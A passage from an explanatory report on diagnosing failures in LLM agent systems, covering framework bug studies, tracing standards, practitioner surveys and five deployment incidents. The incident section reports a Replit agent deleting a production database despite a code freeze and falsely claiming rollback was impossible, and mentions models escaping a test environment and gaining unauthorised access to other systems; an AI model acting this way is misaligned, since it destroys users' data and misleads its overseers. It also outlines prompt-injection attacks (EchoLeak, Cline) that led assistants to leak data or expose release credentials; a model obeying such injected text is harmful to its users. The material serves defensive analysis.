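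Newer models made some parts unnecessary. An earlier harness periodically restarted the agent with a fresh context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context filled. Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, so the engineer dropped the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the generator could work for more than two hours without sprints. The engineer kept the planner because the generator built applications with fewer features without it. The engineer also moved the evaluator to the end of the build, where it still helped with the hardest parts but wasted money on work the generator already did reliably.

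The engineer tested the simpler harness by asking it to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not capture sound. The finished program was far from professional, but the engineer used it to make a short song entirely through prompts.

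One builder's experience does not establish that three agents are better than one at the same cost. For the price of the first harness run, the engineer could have made 20 attempts with the single agent. If each attempt had even a 15% chance of producing a playable game, the chance of getting at least one would have been about 96%, though someone would have had to test them all. The planner also set a more ambitious goal than the original request, so the two systems were not building the same thing. The later simplification coincided with a change of model, and the $124 paid for a different application, so it is unclear from this case how much money the simpler harness saved.

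## Records of practice: bug reports, tracing tools and surveys of teams

The engineer who simplified Anthropic's harness decided what to change partly by reading the evaluator's logs. Other teams depend on logs and traces in the same way. Many also use a framework, a library that supplies ready-made parts of a harness such as the agent loop, memory and hand-offs between agents. In bug reports, feature requests and survey answers, developers describe how well these work. Unlike benchmarks, these records come from real use, but they contain only what somebody noticed and chose to report.

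### Bugs in agent frameworks

Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, examined 409 bugs that developers had reported and fixed in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. They studied faults in the frameworks themselves and excluded mistakes by the model, such as misreading a policy.

| Root cause | Bugs | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
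| General programming fault | 212 | 51.8% | AutoGen gave PowerShell scripts the wrong file extension, so they did not run |
| Agent-specific fault | 88 | 21.5% | A SmolAgents prompt told a manager agent to use the wrong parameter name when delegating |
| Documentation fault | 51 | 12.5% | CrewAI's planning feature needed an OpenAI key, which its documentation did not mention |
| Dependency or environment fault | 47 | 11.5% | Missing or conflicting software packages |
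| User misuse | 11 | 2.7% | Wrong configuration by the developer |

About half of the bugs were ordinary programming mistakes, which developers can find with ordinary methods. The agent-specific faults are harder to recognise because they can look like bad decisions by the model. In one SmolAgents bug, the framework added the agent's plan to the message history without a signal that planning was over, and some models went on planning instead of acting. The fix was to add the message "Execute the plan." In an AutoGen bug, Gemini 2.0 Flash responded only to the last of several system messages. If the kitchen shop had put its returns policy in one system message and its advice on tone in the next, the agent would have followed the advice on tone and ignored the policy. A developer might well have blamed the model or rewritten a sound policy.

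Some bugs appeared only with a particular combination of components. Of the 251 bugs for which the researchers could identify a triggering configuration, about 8% required both a specific model and specific software for connecting to it. Testing either one without the other would have missed these bugs.

*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026), a second and much larger study, classified 5,669 bug reports and 809 feature requests from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT, posted between January 2023 and March 2026. Its main comparison used a sample of 250 bug reports from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few. The most common causes were wrong configuration (18.9%), misuse of the framework's programming interface (13.6%) and changes to that interface that broke existing code (12.0%). Errors in saving and reloading structured data caused 10.6%,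 and model output that the framework could not parse caused 9.4%.

The two studies seem to differ on what a typical bug looks like. The table groups their symptom categories, which match only approximately.

| Symptom | Zhang and colleagues, 409 fixed bugs | Zhu and colleagues, 1,000 sampled reports |
|---|---|---|
| Crash or error | 54.3% | 5.5% |
| Failure to install or start | 11.5% | 9.3% |
| Wrong results or behaviour | 22.0% | 76.0% |
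| Settings or inputs ignored | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Slow or stuck | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Incomplete or incorrect trace | 2.9% | No separate category |
| Other | 3.7% | 2.3% |

Much of the difference comes from definitions. Zhang and colleagues counted any error the framework raised, while Zhu and colleagues counted a crash only if the program stopped or could no longer do its main job. Zhang and colleagues also included only fixed bugs. An error message usually points to a line of code, which makes the bug easier to fix and so more likely to be in the sample.

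Zhu and colleagues conclude that framework bugs often cause silent failures, which is plausible, but their data don't establish it. Their largest category covers any visible difference between expected and actual behaviour, which could include a bug that produced an error message but left the program running. Neither study includes truly silent failures, because failures go unreported when nobody notices them.

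The records also provide little evidence about combining patterns. Zhu and colleagues place 92.3% of the 5,669 bug reports in a single stage of the agent life cycle, which includes planning, tool calls and memory. They assigned each report one main cause, and Zhang and colleagues excluded reports that described several bugs, so neither study can show how often a failure requires two faults at once.

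The percentages are also not estimates of how common each bug is in practice. LangChain accounted for 57% of the issues that Zhu and colleagues originally collected, but a quarter of their comparison sample. Zhang and colleagues randomly selected 100 of LangChain's 419 candidate issues so that LangChain would not dominate their sample. A framework with many users will also receive more bug reports than an equally faulty one with few users.

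### When the trace itself is wrong

Twelve of the 409 fixed bugs, or 2.9%, made the framework's own trace incomplete or incorrect. In one of them, AutoGen's log of a model call left out the list of tools the model could choose from. If the refund agent had guessed a delivery date without looking up the order, a developer would need that list to tell whether the model had made a poor choice or the harness had failed to offer the lookup tool.

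A faulty trace is worse than an ordinary bug because every other diagnosis depends on the trace. A judge model that reads it, a replay that starts from it and a developer who searches it all use the same wrong evidence. The agent may still run well, so the team notices missing information only when it needs it. Fixing the logging code at that point helps only future runs.

The same problem can affect the history that an agent reads. Zhang and colleagues started with a bug in AutoGen's structured logs and found a similar one in LangChain, where saving a conversation dropped details of the tool calls. An agent that reloaded the conversation would lack part of the record of what it had done. LangChain's maintainers acknowledged the bug but suggested that users move to a newer memory feature.

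Monitoring can also cause an agent to fail. Zhu and colleagues attribute 3.8% of their sampled reports to faults in monitoring or tracing code, some of which interrupted the run. For example, when the monitoring code could not verify a network certificate, the error stopped the main task.

Twelve bugs is probably an undercount, since somebody has to read a trace closely to notice that part of it is missing. The frameworks' execution and monitoring code also gets little testing. Only 31% of the fixes to it came with a test, compared with 66% of the fixes to the code that coordinates agents.

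### Classifying failures in multi-agent runs

Bug reports help locate faults in frameworks, but agents can also fail when the code works as intended. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such failures in traces from seven multi-agent frameworks. Its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has 14 kinds of failure, developed by studying 150 traces.

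Three annotators then applied the categories independently to 15 traces and reached a kappa, a measure of agreement much like Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.88. A language model labelled most of the full collection of 1,642 traces, and its labels agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.77. The failures fell into three groups:

- **Specification and system design (44.2%).** Examples are disobeying the task's requirements, repeating steps and losing the conversation history.
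- **Misalignment between agents (32.3%).** An agent might fail to ask for clarification, or ignore what another agent told it.
- **Verification (23.5%).** The system checks its work badly or not at all.

The annotators' agreement is impressive, though 15 traces is a small test. They also only had to agree on the kind of failure, which seems easier than agreeing on the decisive step. The experts who labelled TraceElephant, for example, reached only 0.64 on a similar scale when they had to name that step.

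A developer may not be able to work out what to repair from a failure's category alone. The approval in the kettle run would count as a verification failure whether the reviewer reasoned badly about the policy or never received it.

The three shares are percentages of the failures found, so they don't measure how often a multi-agent system fails, and they would change with a different mix of frameworks, tasks or models. A model assigned most of the labels, so a systematic error in its labelling would also shift the shares. They are stronger evidence that problems with coordination and checking each cause many failures than that the gap between the two is 9 percentage points.

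MAST is also based on teams whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own private context, as the kitchen shop's agent and a courier company's agent would. Three MAST categories, including the loss of a shared conversation history, no longer apply to these teams, and new ones appear, such as an agent never finding out that another agent has the ability it needs. Debugging is likely to be harder in these teams, because neither company would have the whole trace.

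### What a tracing tool records

A tracing tool stores a run as nested spans, each a timed record of one operation with a link to the larger operation that contains it. Here is how the kettle run might look, with invented times, if the refund agent also reported the payment to the shop's accounts agent.

```
invoke_agent refund_agent                 17.2 s
├── plan                                   2.1 s
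│   └── chat (model call)                  2.0 s
├── chat (model call)                      1.6 s
├── execute_tool look_up_order             0.3 s
├── chat (model call)                      1.5 s
├── execute_tool search_policy             0.4 s
├── chat (model call)                      2.8 s
├── execute_tool issue_refund              0.9 s
├── chat (model call: review)              2.4 s
├── chat (model call)                      1.3 s
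├── execute_tool close_ticket              0.3 s
└── invoke_agent accounts_agent            3.4 s
    ├── chat (model call)                  2.2 s
    └── execute_tool record_refund         0.9 s
```

The names follow conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records and exports this kind of data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a span for each call in which a model writes a response or requests a tool. Each span can record the model's name and the number of tokens used. The project's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for agents.

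Even without any text, this tree shows that the review starts after the refund, so the review could not have prevented the payment. The tree also shows which steps are slow and which calls use the most tokens.

The trace doesn't show why the refund was wrong, because every operation succeeded and the conventions leave out the text of prompts and responses by default. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, says a developer can usually fix a slow database query without reading the customer's data, but usually has to read the prompt to understand a bad answer from a model. In tests of failure attribution, judges also did much better when the trace included each call's input.

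The text is optional for good reason, since a refund agent's prompts contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. The kitchen shop could record everything and delete it after a few days, or remove personal details before recording. It could also store less by keeping only the name and version of every document in each call. The developer could then see that the policy document was missing from the reviewer's input without reading anything a customer wrote.

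Even a trace with full text does not show a model's private reasoning. Wang (2026) notes this limit of spans in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry. In the kettle run, the working note happens to reveal the mistake. If the model had requested the refund without writing a note, the developer would have to guess the reason or replay the run to test a guess.

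A trace also omits the state of the world outside the agent unless a tool returns it. The trace shows the document that the policy search returned, but not that the shop replaced it an hour later. The refund tool returns "success" whether or not the customer was owed the money.

Tracing tools also record only the operations they have been set up to observe. Many companies send their model calls through a gateway, a server that can log them all in one place. Wang explains that the gateway does not capture planning code or tools that run inside the agent, so these must be recorded separately. A trace can therefore look complete even when a whole part of the agent is missing from it.

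### An unfinished standard

Shared names matter because one run can involve software from several companies. If the refund agent's framework and the accounts agent's framework use different names for the same thing, a developer has to match up the names before following a payment from one agent to the other.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still in development. The project moved them into their own repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang. Both OpenTelemetry pages on spans are marked "Development", the first of three stages ending in "Stable". In May, Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version.

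The names have changed. Greptime lists five releases with changes to the AI conventions, the first of which replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A dashboard that still searched for the old name after an update might show no model calls, and no error message would appear. Later releases added records of evaluations, document retrieval and whole workflows. Teams can use the conventions now, but they need to pin the version and check after each update that the data still arrives.

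Well-known products already support the standard in part. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability Trial* reports that LangSmith, from the makers of LangChain, can exchange data with other OpenTelemetry tools, and that Langfuse bases its tracing on the standard. *AgentFixer*, an IBM paper by Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026), describes a trade-off that developers still face. A tool built for one framework can show more of that framework's internal workings, but a team that changes frameworks may have to replace it. Tools based on OpenTelemetry are easier to move between frameworks but record less detail.

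### Replay, attribution and security alerts

Replaying an agent's run requires the run's state as well as a trace of what happened. Some frameworks, such as LangGraph, save an agent's state as it works, so a developer can resume from a saved point. The OpenTelemetry conventions standardise only the trace, so a team that wants a faithful replay has to build the rest, including a test version of every tool that has side effects.

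Automatic diagnosis exists but is less established than tracing. Mulian and colleagues say the usual products offer traces, measurements of time and tokens, and evaluation on sets of examples. In their view, these tools show what happened, and the open problem is to decide whether it should have happened. Their system, built for IBM's agent CUGA, adds fifteen detectors for problems such as malformed output, contradictory prompts and actions that do not match the stated reasoning. Two more tools then search for root causes, one using the model's outputs and the other using the detectors' results.

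Mulian and colleagues say that the detectors may flag more than 80% of model calls in complex workflows. With that many warnings, a developer can't tell from the warnings alone which call led to the failure, so the second tool has to group them by severity and type.

Detectors work best on failures with a clear form. Output that the next component could not read caused about 38% of CUGA's task failures, and simple code can catch many of those. The error in the kettle run is harder to catch because the output was well formed. Checking the agent's action against its reasoning would have missed it, since the refund matched the working note. Comparing numbers would also have missed it, since "60 days" appears in both the policy and the note.

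OpenTelemetry also has a standard way to attach an evaluation to a span, with a score, a label and an explanation. Wang points out that this only records the judgement, and something else has to make it. If the shop stored its reviewer's verdicts this way, the trace of the kettle run would carry the label "Approved" even if that verdict was wrong.

Tracing tools are only beginning to cover security. TrueFoundry's product displays its guardrail checks in the same tree as the model calls, so a developer can see a blocked request in the run where it happened. An attack that nothing blocks is much harder to see, because a refund produces the same spans whether an attacker or a misreading caused it. If a tool stores each run separately, developers also can't trace an attack through memory back to its source unless the harness records which run wrote each note.

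Developers ask for better diagnosis, though it is not their most common request. Of the feature requests that Zhu and colleagues classified, 8.9% were for more visibility into what the agent was doing, and 3.1% concerned reliability or security. The most common request, at 18.5%, was for more flexible ways to organise agents. Teams that need detailed diagnosis may buy a separate product instead of asking for it in a free framework.

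### What teams say they do

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked developers how they build and check agents that people use. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025, then focused on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or a pilot phase. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

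| Practice | Share | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 in the survey |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 in the survey |
| People check the output | 74% | 31 in the survey |
| A model judges the output | 52% | 31 in the survey |
| The developers set the sequence of tasks in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
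| The team has no benchmark set of its own | 75% | 20 interviews |
| The team wrote its own code instead of using a framework | 85% | 20 interviews |

Many of these systems are closer to workflows than to agents that choose their own path. One handles insurance approvals for clinicians in a fixed order: it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A model has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order. Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without such limits, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with automatic tests.

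The teams had practical reasons for relying on people. Some worked in regulated fields where they could not get public test data, and spent months making their own. Others waited a long time to learn whether an answer was right, because an insurance mistake may become apparent only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. All the interviewed teams that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. On some teams, the judge sent doubtful answers to an expert, who also checked a random sample of the confident ones. The random sample is important because a review can be wrong without showing any sign of doubt, as happened in the kettle run.

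Security came second to correctness. The interviewed teams mostly relied on design restrictions, such as giving an agent read-only access. An agent restricted this way can't issue a wrong refund, but it can still leak data if it can send messages, and 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data.

The samples were small and not random, so the percentages are very uncertain. Even in a random sample of 31, a result of 74% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues found interviewees through their professional networks and referrals from other interviewees, and found survey respondents largely through events connected with their university and through social media. Teams with a successful agent were probably more willing to talk than teams that had given up. Pan and colleagues describe the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work,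 not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Estimates of framework use vary greatly with the sample. In the interviews, 17 of 20 teams had written their own code, but 61% of survey respondents with deployed agents used a framework. If the interviews better represent large deployments, the two studies of framework bugs describe software that many of the most experienced teams avoid. Those teams' bugs would be in private code, where outside researchers cannot count them.

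Thirteen companies, including the AI vendors Amazon, Google and IBM, supported the work with gifts. IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo also employed some of the researchers. The results do little to promote autonomous agents, so the age of the data is a bigger concern than the funding. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, and some may since have relaxed their limits on how many steps an agent can take.

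In a much larger survey, published in October 2026, the monitoring software vendor Splunk questioned 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% frequently used agents to find out why a system had failed, and 56% had no way to measure the quality of those agents' output. The 56% figure covers only agents that diagnose outages, but it is still worrying because a confident wrong diagnosis can send engineers to repair the wrong component.

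In the same survey, 85% of respondents said it was important to detect when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they could do so reliably. Nobody tested whether they could, so the 58% measures only their confidence. About half said their monitoring tools were not designed for AI. The company behind the survey sells newer tools, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

Some of the other answers are less obviously useful to the sponsor. Half of the organisations had received an unexpectedly high bill for monitoring data that year. Of the respondents, 14% said recovery from failures had become slower since they introduced agents, and 38% said their organisation had not decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that gets stuck in a loop and calls an internal service thousands of times a minute. The engineering team sees a performance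 problem while the security team sees a possible attack, and each may start its own investigation unless they share a trace.

### How this compares with mature software practice

Reproducible builds are one way ordinary software teams make failures easier to reproduce and compare. The same source code always produces exactly the same program, so developers can be sure they are testing the version that failed. An agent's developer can save the prompt, tool descriptions and model name, but a hosted model may still respond differently to the same input, and its provider may eventually withdraw it. One team told Pan and colleagues that it kept older models running beside new ones because upgrades broke its agent.

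Developers also use regression tests, which they add when they fix a bug and rerun after every later change. Even in the frameworks, which are ordinary code, only 44% of the fixes that Zhang and colleagues examined came with a test, or 51% excluding documentation fixes. Five of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had a benchmark set. Four of them built it from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and the kitchen shop could do the same with the kettle ticket.

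One run of that ticket would prove little, however. If the agent still misread the policy one time in four, the shop would need 11 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing the mistake again (1 − 0.75¹¹ ≈ 96%). With 200 saved tickets, it would need 2,200 runs after every change to the prompt, whereas a conventional program would normally need one run of each test.

Mature practice also includes shared formats for describing problems. Security teams use the same CVE number for a known software vulnerability, so they can tell when two reports concern the same flaw. Taxonomies of agent failures, however, classify the same failure differently. The wrong approval in the kettle run would fall under verification in MAST and count as a reflection error in *AgentDebug*. Zhang and colleagues would leave it out because the framework worked correctly. As a result, researchers can't add up the published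 counts to find out how often reviewing models approve bad decisions.

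## Incident reports: what went wrong in deployed agents

Incident reports can show how a single failure unfolded, who noticed it and how long the repair took, which developers learn little about from bug counts. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public documentation to trace them from the agent's permissions to the repair: a data leak, a deleted database, an unauthorised software release, a decline in quality and a theft. They also help in judging whether combining patterns causes harm in practice, because in some of them a single missing permission check explains the damage.

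### EchoLeak: one e-mail to an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a user's work by searching the e-mails, files and other Microsoft services connected to the user's account and adding what it finds to the model's context. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data from that context by sending the user one e-mail, even if the user clicked on nothing. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this attack an extended variant of a familiar one, in which injected text makes a model put private data into the web address of a link to the attacker's server.

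The researchers knew the cause because they had built the attack themselves, but the repair took longer. Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised a patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 and rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Users got the fix without installing anything.

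Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The flaw is a proven way to leak data, but it has no known victims. The lack of known victims is less reassuring than it would be for a flaw that destroys data, because a stolen file stays in place and the theft can go unnoticed. Microsoft can search its own logs for signs of an attack, but outsiders have to rely on what it reports.

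Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that got past several checks one after another, including a classifier trained to spot injected instructions and a filter that removes links. A single missing check therefore does not explain the leak, and the attack did not depend on planning, reflection or a second agent. Willison blames the "lethal trifecta" of private data, outside text and an outgoing connection. Copilot needs the first two to be useful, which leaves the outgoing connection as the part to restrict.

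### Replit: a deleted production database

Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build a web app around a database of business executives. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, says Lemkin was nine days into the work when the failure happened. The agent could write code, change data and reach the production database, which holds an app's live data, even though it was only supposed to be developing the app.

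Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. On 18 July he posted that it had deleted the whole database anyway. The Stack quotes him asking how anyone could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

The damage was obvious at once, and two days later the chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that an agent in development had deleted production data. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. A more trusting user might have given up on data that could still be restored.

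Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also offered a refund and promised a post-mortem, according to NDTV. The separation does not depend on the model's behavior, so Replit could introduce it without first finding out why the model had issued the command.

One missing permission check is enough to explain this case. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, like the time limits in the kitchen shop's returns policy. Nine days of accumulated history may have made the model more likely to disregard the freeze, but that is a guess. Either way, the database would have survived if the agent had not been able to write to it. The false statement about the rollback is a separate failure that database permissions would not have prevented.

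### Cline: a bug report that led to a release

In early 2026, Cline, which makes a coding agent, also used a model to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the harness inserted its title into the model's prompt. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, tested this setup on a copy of Cline's code and concluded that a malicious title could give an attacker a way to reach the company's official releases. The AI Incident Database, which collects press and company reports of AI failures, includes Khan's account in its entry on the case.

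The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* suggests that Cline could have repaired the flaw much earlier:

- **31 January:** by this date an attacker had opened and closed a series of test reports.
- **7 February:** Khan sent a last e-mail to warn Cline and got no answer.
- **9 February:** Khan published the findings, and Cline merged a fix about 30 minutes later.
- **17 February:** an unauthorised party released version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

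The release's only change was that installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the user's computer. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the intruder had used a compromised publishing token, which lets whoever holds it issue new versions. About eight hours later, Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token. The post-mortem stresses that the release delivered no malicious code, but the intruder could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

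If the intruder got the token through the bug-sorting agent, as the timeline implies, the theft must have happened before the fix on 9 February. The token still worked eight days later. A team that repairs an injection flaw also has to replace every credential the agent could have exposed, because the repair does not revoke stolen credentials.

The published explanation does not involve planning, memory or review. Like the refund agent, an agent that sorts bug reports has to read strangers' text, but it does not need a route to the release system. Without that route, a successful injection could only have mislabelled bug reports.

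### Claude Code: three changes that looked like one decline

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. From March 2026 onwards, users complained that it had become worse at this, though nobody had attacked it and it had not destroyed anything. Fortune (2026) reports cancelled subscriptions and quotes a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD who called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes in the harness.

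| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days in use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Answers seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| New instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Lower coding quality |

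The first change, lowering the default effort from high to medium, was deliberate. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen, and internal tests had shown only a slight loss of quality at medium. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the default.

The second was a bug in how the harness cleared the model's old reasoning. It was supposed to do this once, when a session had been idle for over an hour, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working, but without the record of why it had made its earlier edits and tool calls. The clearing also kept changing the text sent to the model, so the service could not reuse its stored copy of earlier input. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

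The third change was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests found no harm. In a broader set of tests run after the complaints, the instruction lowered the score on one test by 3%. A drop that small is easy to miss. If a success rate falls from 60% to 57%, developers comparing two separate sets of runs need about 4,200 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it.

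Anthropic began investigating in early March and had fixed everything by 20 April. At first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its tests reproduced the problem. The bug alone took more than a week to find and confirm. It had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and affected only sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions.

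Only the first two changes overlapped, for twelve days, which was enough to make repairs hard to judge. Anthropic restored the higher effort level on 7 April, but for three more days the bug would have made the agent forgetful in old sessions. Users who returned to one could reasonably have concluded that the higher setting did not help. Six days after the bug was fixed, the new instruction gave users another reason to complain.

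Anthropic responded by changing its testing. More of its staff now have to use the same version as the public. Each change to the system prompt goes through a broad set of tests on every model, with ablations of individual lines, and changes that might reduce quality reach users gradually. The company also had its newer model, Opus 4.7, review the faulty code. Given access to all the relevant repositories, it found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the reviewers already knew there was a bug, and the post does not give a false-alarm rate for sound code.

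Of the five cases, this one most supports the view that combining parts makes failures hard to trace. No permission check would have helped. Anthropic says the bug arose where context management, its API and the model's extended reasoning meet, so a test of any one of them could pass. The mistake was still ordinary: code ran repeatedly when it should have run once. The combination mainly explains why the bug took so long to find, although much of the delay came from other experiments and the normal variability of a model's work.

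Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar incident from the year before, in which three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. Then too, the first complaints looked like normal variation, and the company investigated only when they became more frequent in late August. The bugs were in the systems that run the model, so a developer whose agent suddenly gets worse may find nothing wrong in the agent's own code.

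### Binance: the victim's own AI tool

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. In one step of the attack, the hackers used an AI tool that Binance had built for its own staff. The tool gave them a way to get from one engineer's computer to two others. Binance's report, as journalists have described it, does not explain what the tool was for.

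The preparations began in June, when an engineer who worked on Binance's wallets, the accounts that hold the exchange's cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered program from a search advertisement. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the passwords, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallet team. In September they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and set an assignment that contained malicious code. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and the AI tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third. Muncaster reports that the first engineer's computer held a token for deploying software (*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, 2026). On 29 October the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own program, and five wallets sent out 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes.

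Binance discovered the theft through an internal alert about large transfers, when the money was already leaving. The kitchen shop's review has the same weakness, since it happens after payment. Suspending withdrawals did not stop every transfer, and staff had to devise new procedures to cancel the authorisations the attackers had obtained. The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance froze about $2.85 billion and published its initial report five days after the theft.

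The exchange has since rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, including the tool's access controls. It also replaced the affected computers, revoked the engineers' credentials and tightened the risk controls on its wallets.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the AI tool was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, and says, "None of it required a model." Cybore sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal could benefit commercially from concern about fake interviews, but Binance's own account supports the list.

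Segal also calls this the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The Cline release raised the same question eight months earlier, on a much smaller scale.

It is still unclear how much the AI mattered. The attackers may have given the model instructions, or they may only have used the tool's access to other computers, in which case ordinary remote-administration software would have worked just as well. Nothing published so far points to planning, reflection or cooperation between agents. The permissions explain more of the incident, because however the attackers reached the first engineer's computer, they would have needed another way in if the token on it had been narrower or if a limit on large transfers had applied before the money left.

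### Failures that nobody reports

Each of these cases proves that a particular kind of failure can happen, but they don't help to estimate how often, because nobody has published how many comparable agents ran without trouble. The cases also became public for reasons that have little to do with how common the failures are. Lemkin had an audience on social media, security researchers build their reputations by publishing flaws, Cline's releases are open to inspection, and Binance could not have hidden the loss of $6.3 billion.

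Even serious failures can go unnoticed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (TechTarget, *When AI agents go rogue*, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. One of these incidents went undetected for months.

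People may also keep quiet about what they notice. Segal points out that an engineer who suspects a fake interview can't report it without admitting that they looked for another job on a company laptop. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but suggests that employers promise in advance not to punish anyone who makes such a report.

The gaps can lead a team to the wrong repair. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent handles 1,000 tickets in a month, wrongly pays 40 refunds and wrongly refuses 10. Five of the customers who were wrongly refused complain, and none of those who were wrongly paid do, so the shop concludes that its agent is too strict. If it then relaxes the prompt, the agent will wrongly pay even more refunds, which was already its more common error.

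Published cases probably lean towards simple causes because these are easier to identify and report. A company can describe a missing permission in a sentence and announce that it has been added. When a vague plan, an incomplete note and a weak review together produce a wrong decision, the team may never work out what happened, and so has little to publish. Permissions explain most of the damage in these cases, which is good evidence that they matter, but we can't conclude from this that interactions between patterns are rare.

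The shop can learn more about wrong refunds by checking closed tickets at random instead of waiting for complaints. If it checked the decisions in 100 of the month's 1,000 tickets against the policy, it would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 40 wrong refunds, and would expect to find four.

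## The argument for keeping agents simple, and the replies

Once the kitchen shop knows how often its agent pays wrong refunds, it has to decide whether to add parts to the agent or remove some. Many practitioners would advise it to keep the agent simple for now. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers cannot reliably locate the cause of a failure in an agent that combines patterns.
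2. They cannot reliably contain text that an outsider injects into it.
3. Tools, standards and everyday practice lag behind what developers are building.
4. Simpler designs are good enough for many tasks.
5. Developers should therefore add a pattern only when a measured gain justifies it, until these gaps close.

The premises are well supported. The best judge models miss the faulty step in about half of short traces and three fifths of long ones. People also struggle, and Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that choosing the decisive step can take substantial expertise in the task. Adaptive attacks get past most published defences. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies lists immature standards and gaps in security tools as risks in themselves. On one set of real software problems, a bare command-line loop came within four problems of a full-featured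 harness.

However, an agent with tool use alone can already read a malicious ticket and pay a refund, so removing its plan or its review would not solve the injection problem. The argument works only if each added pattern makes the problem worse. The agencies say that it does, writing that every component "widens the attack surface". This is true of memory, which makes delayed attacks possible, but doubtful for a component that can only block a payment.

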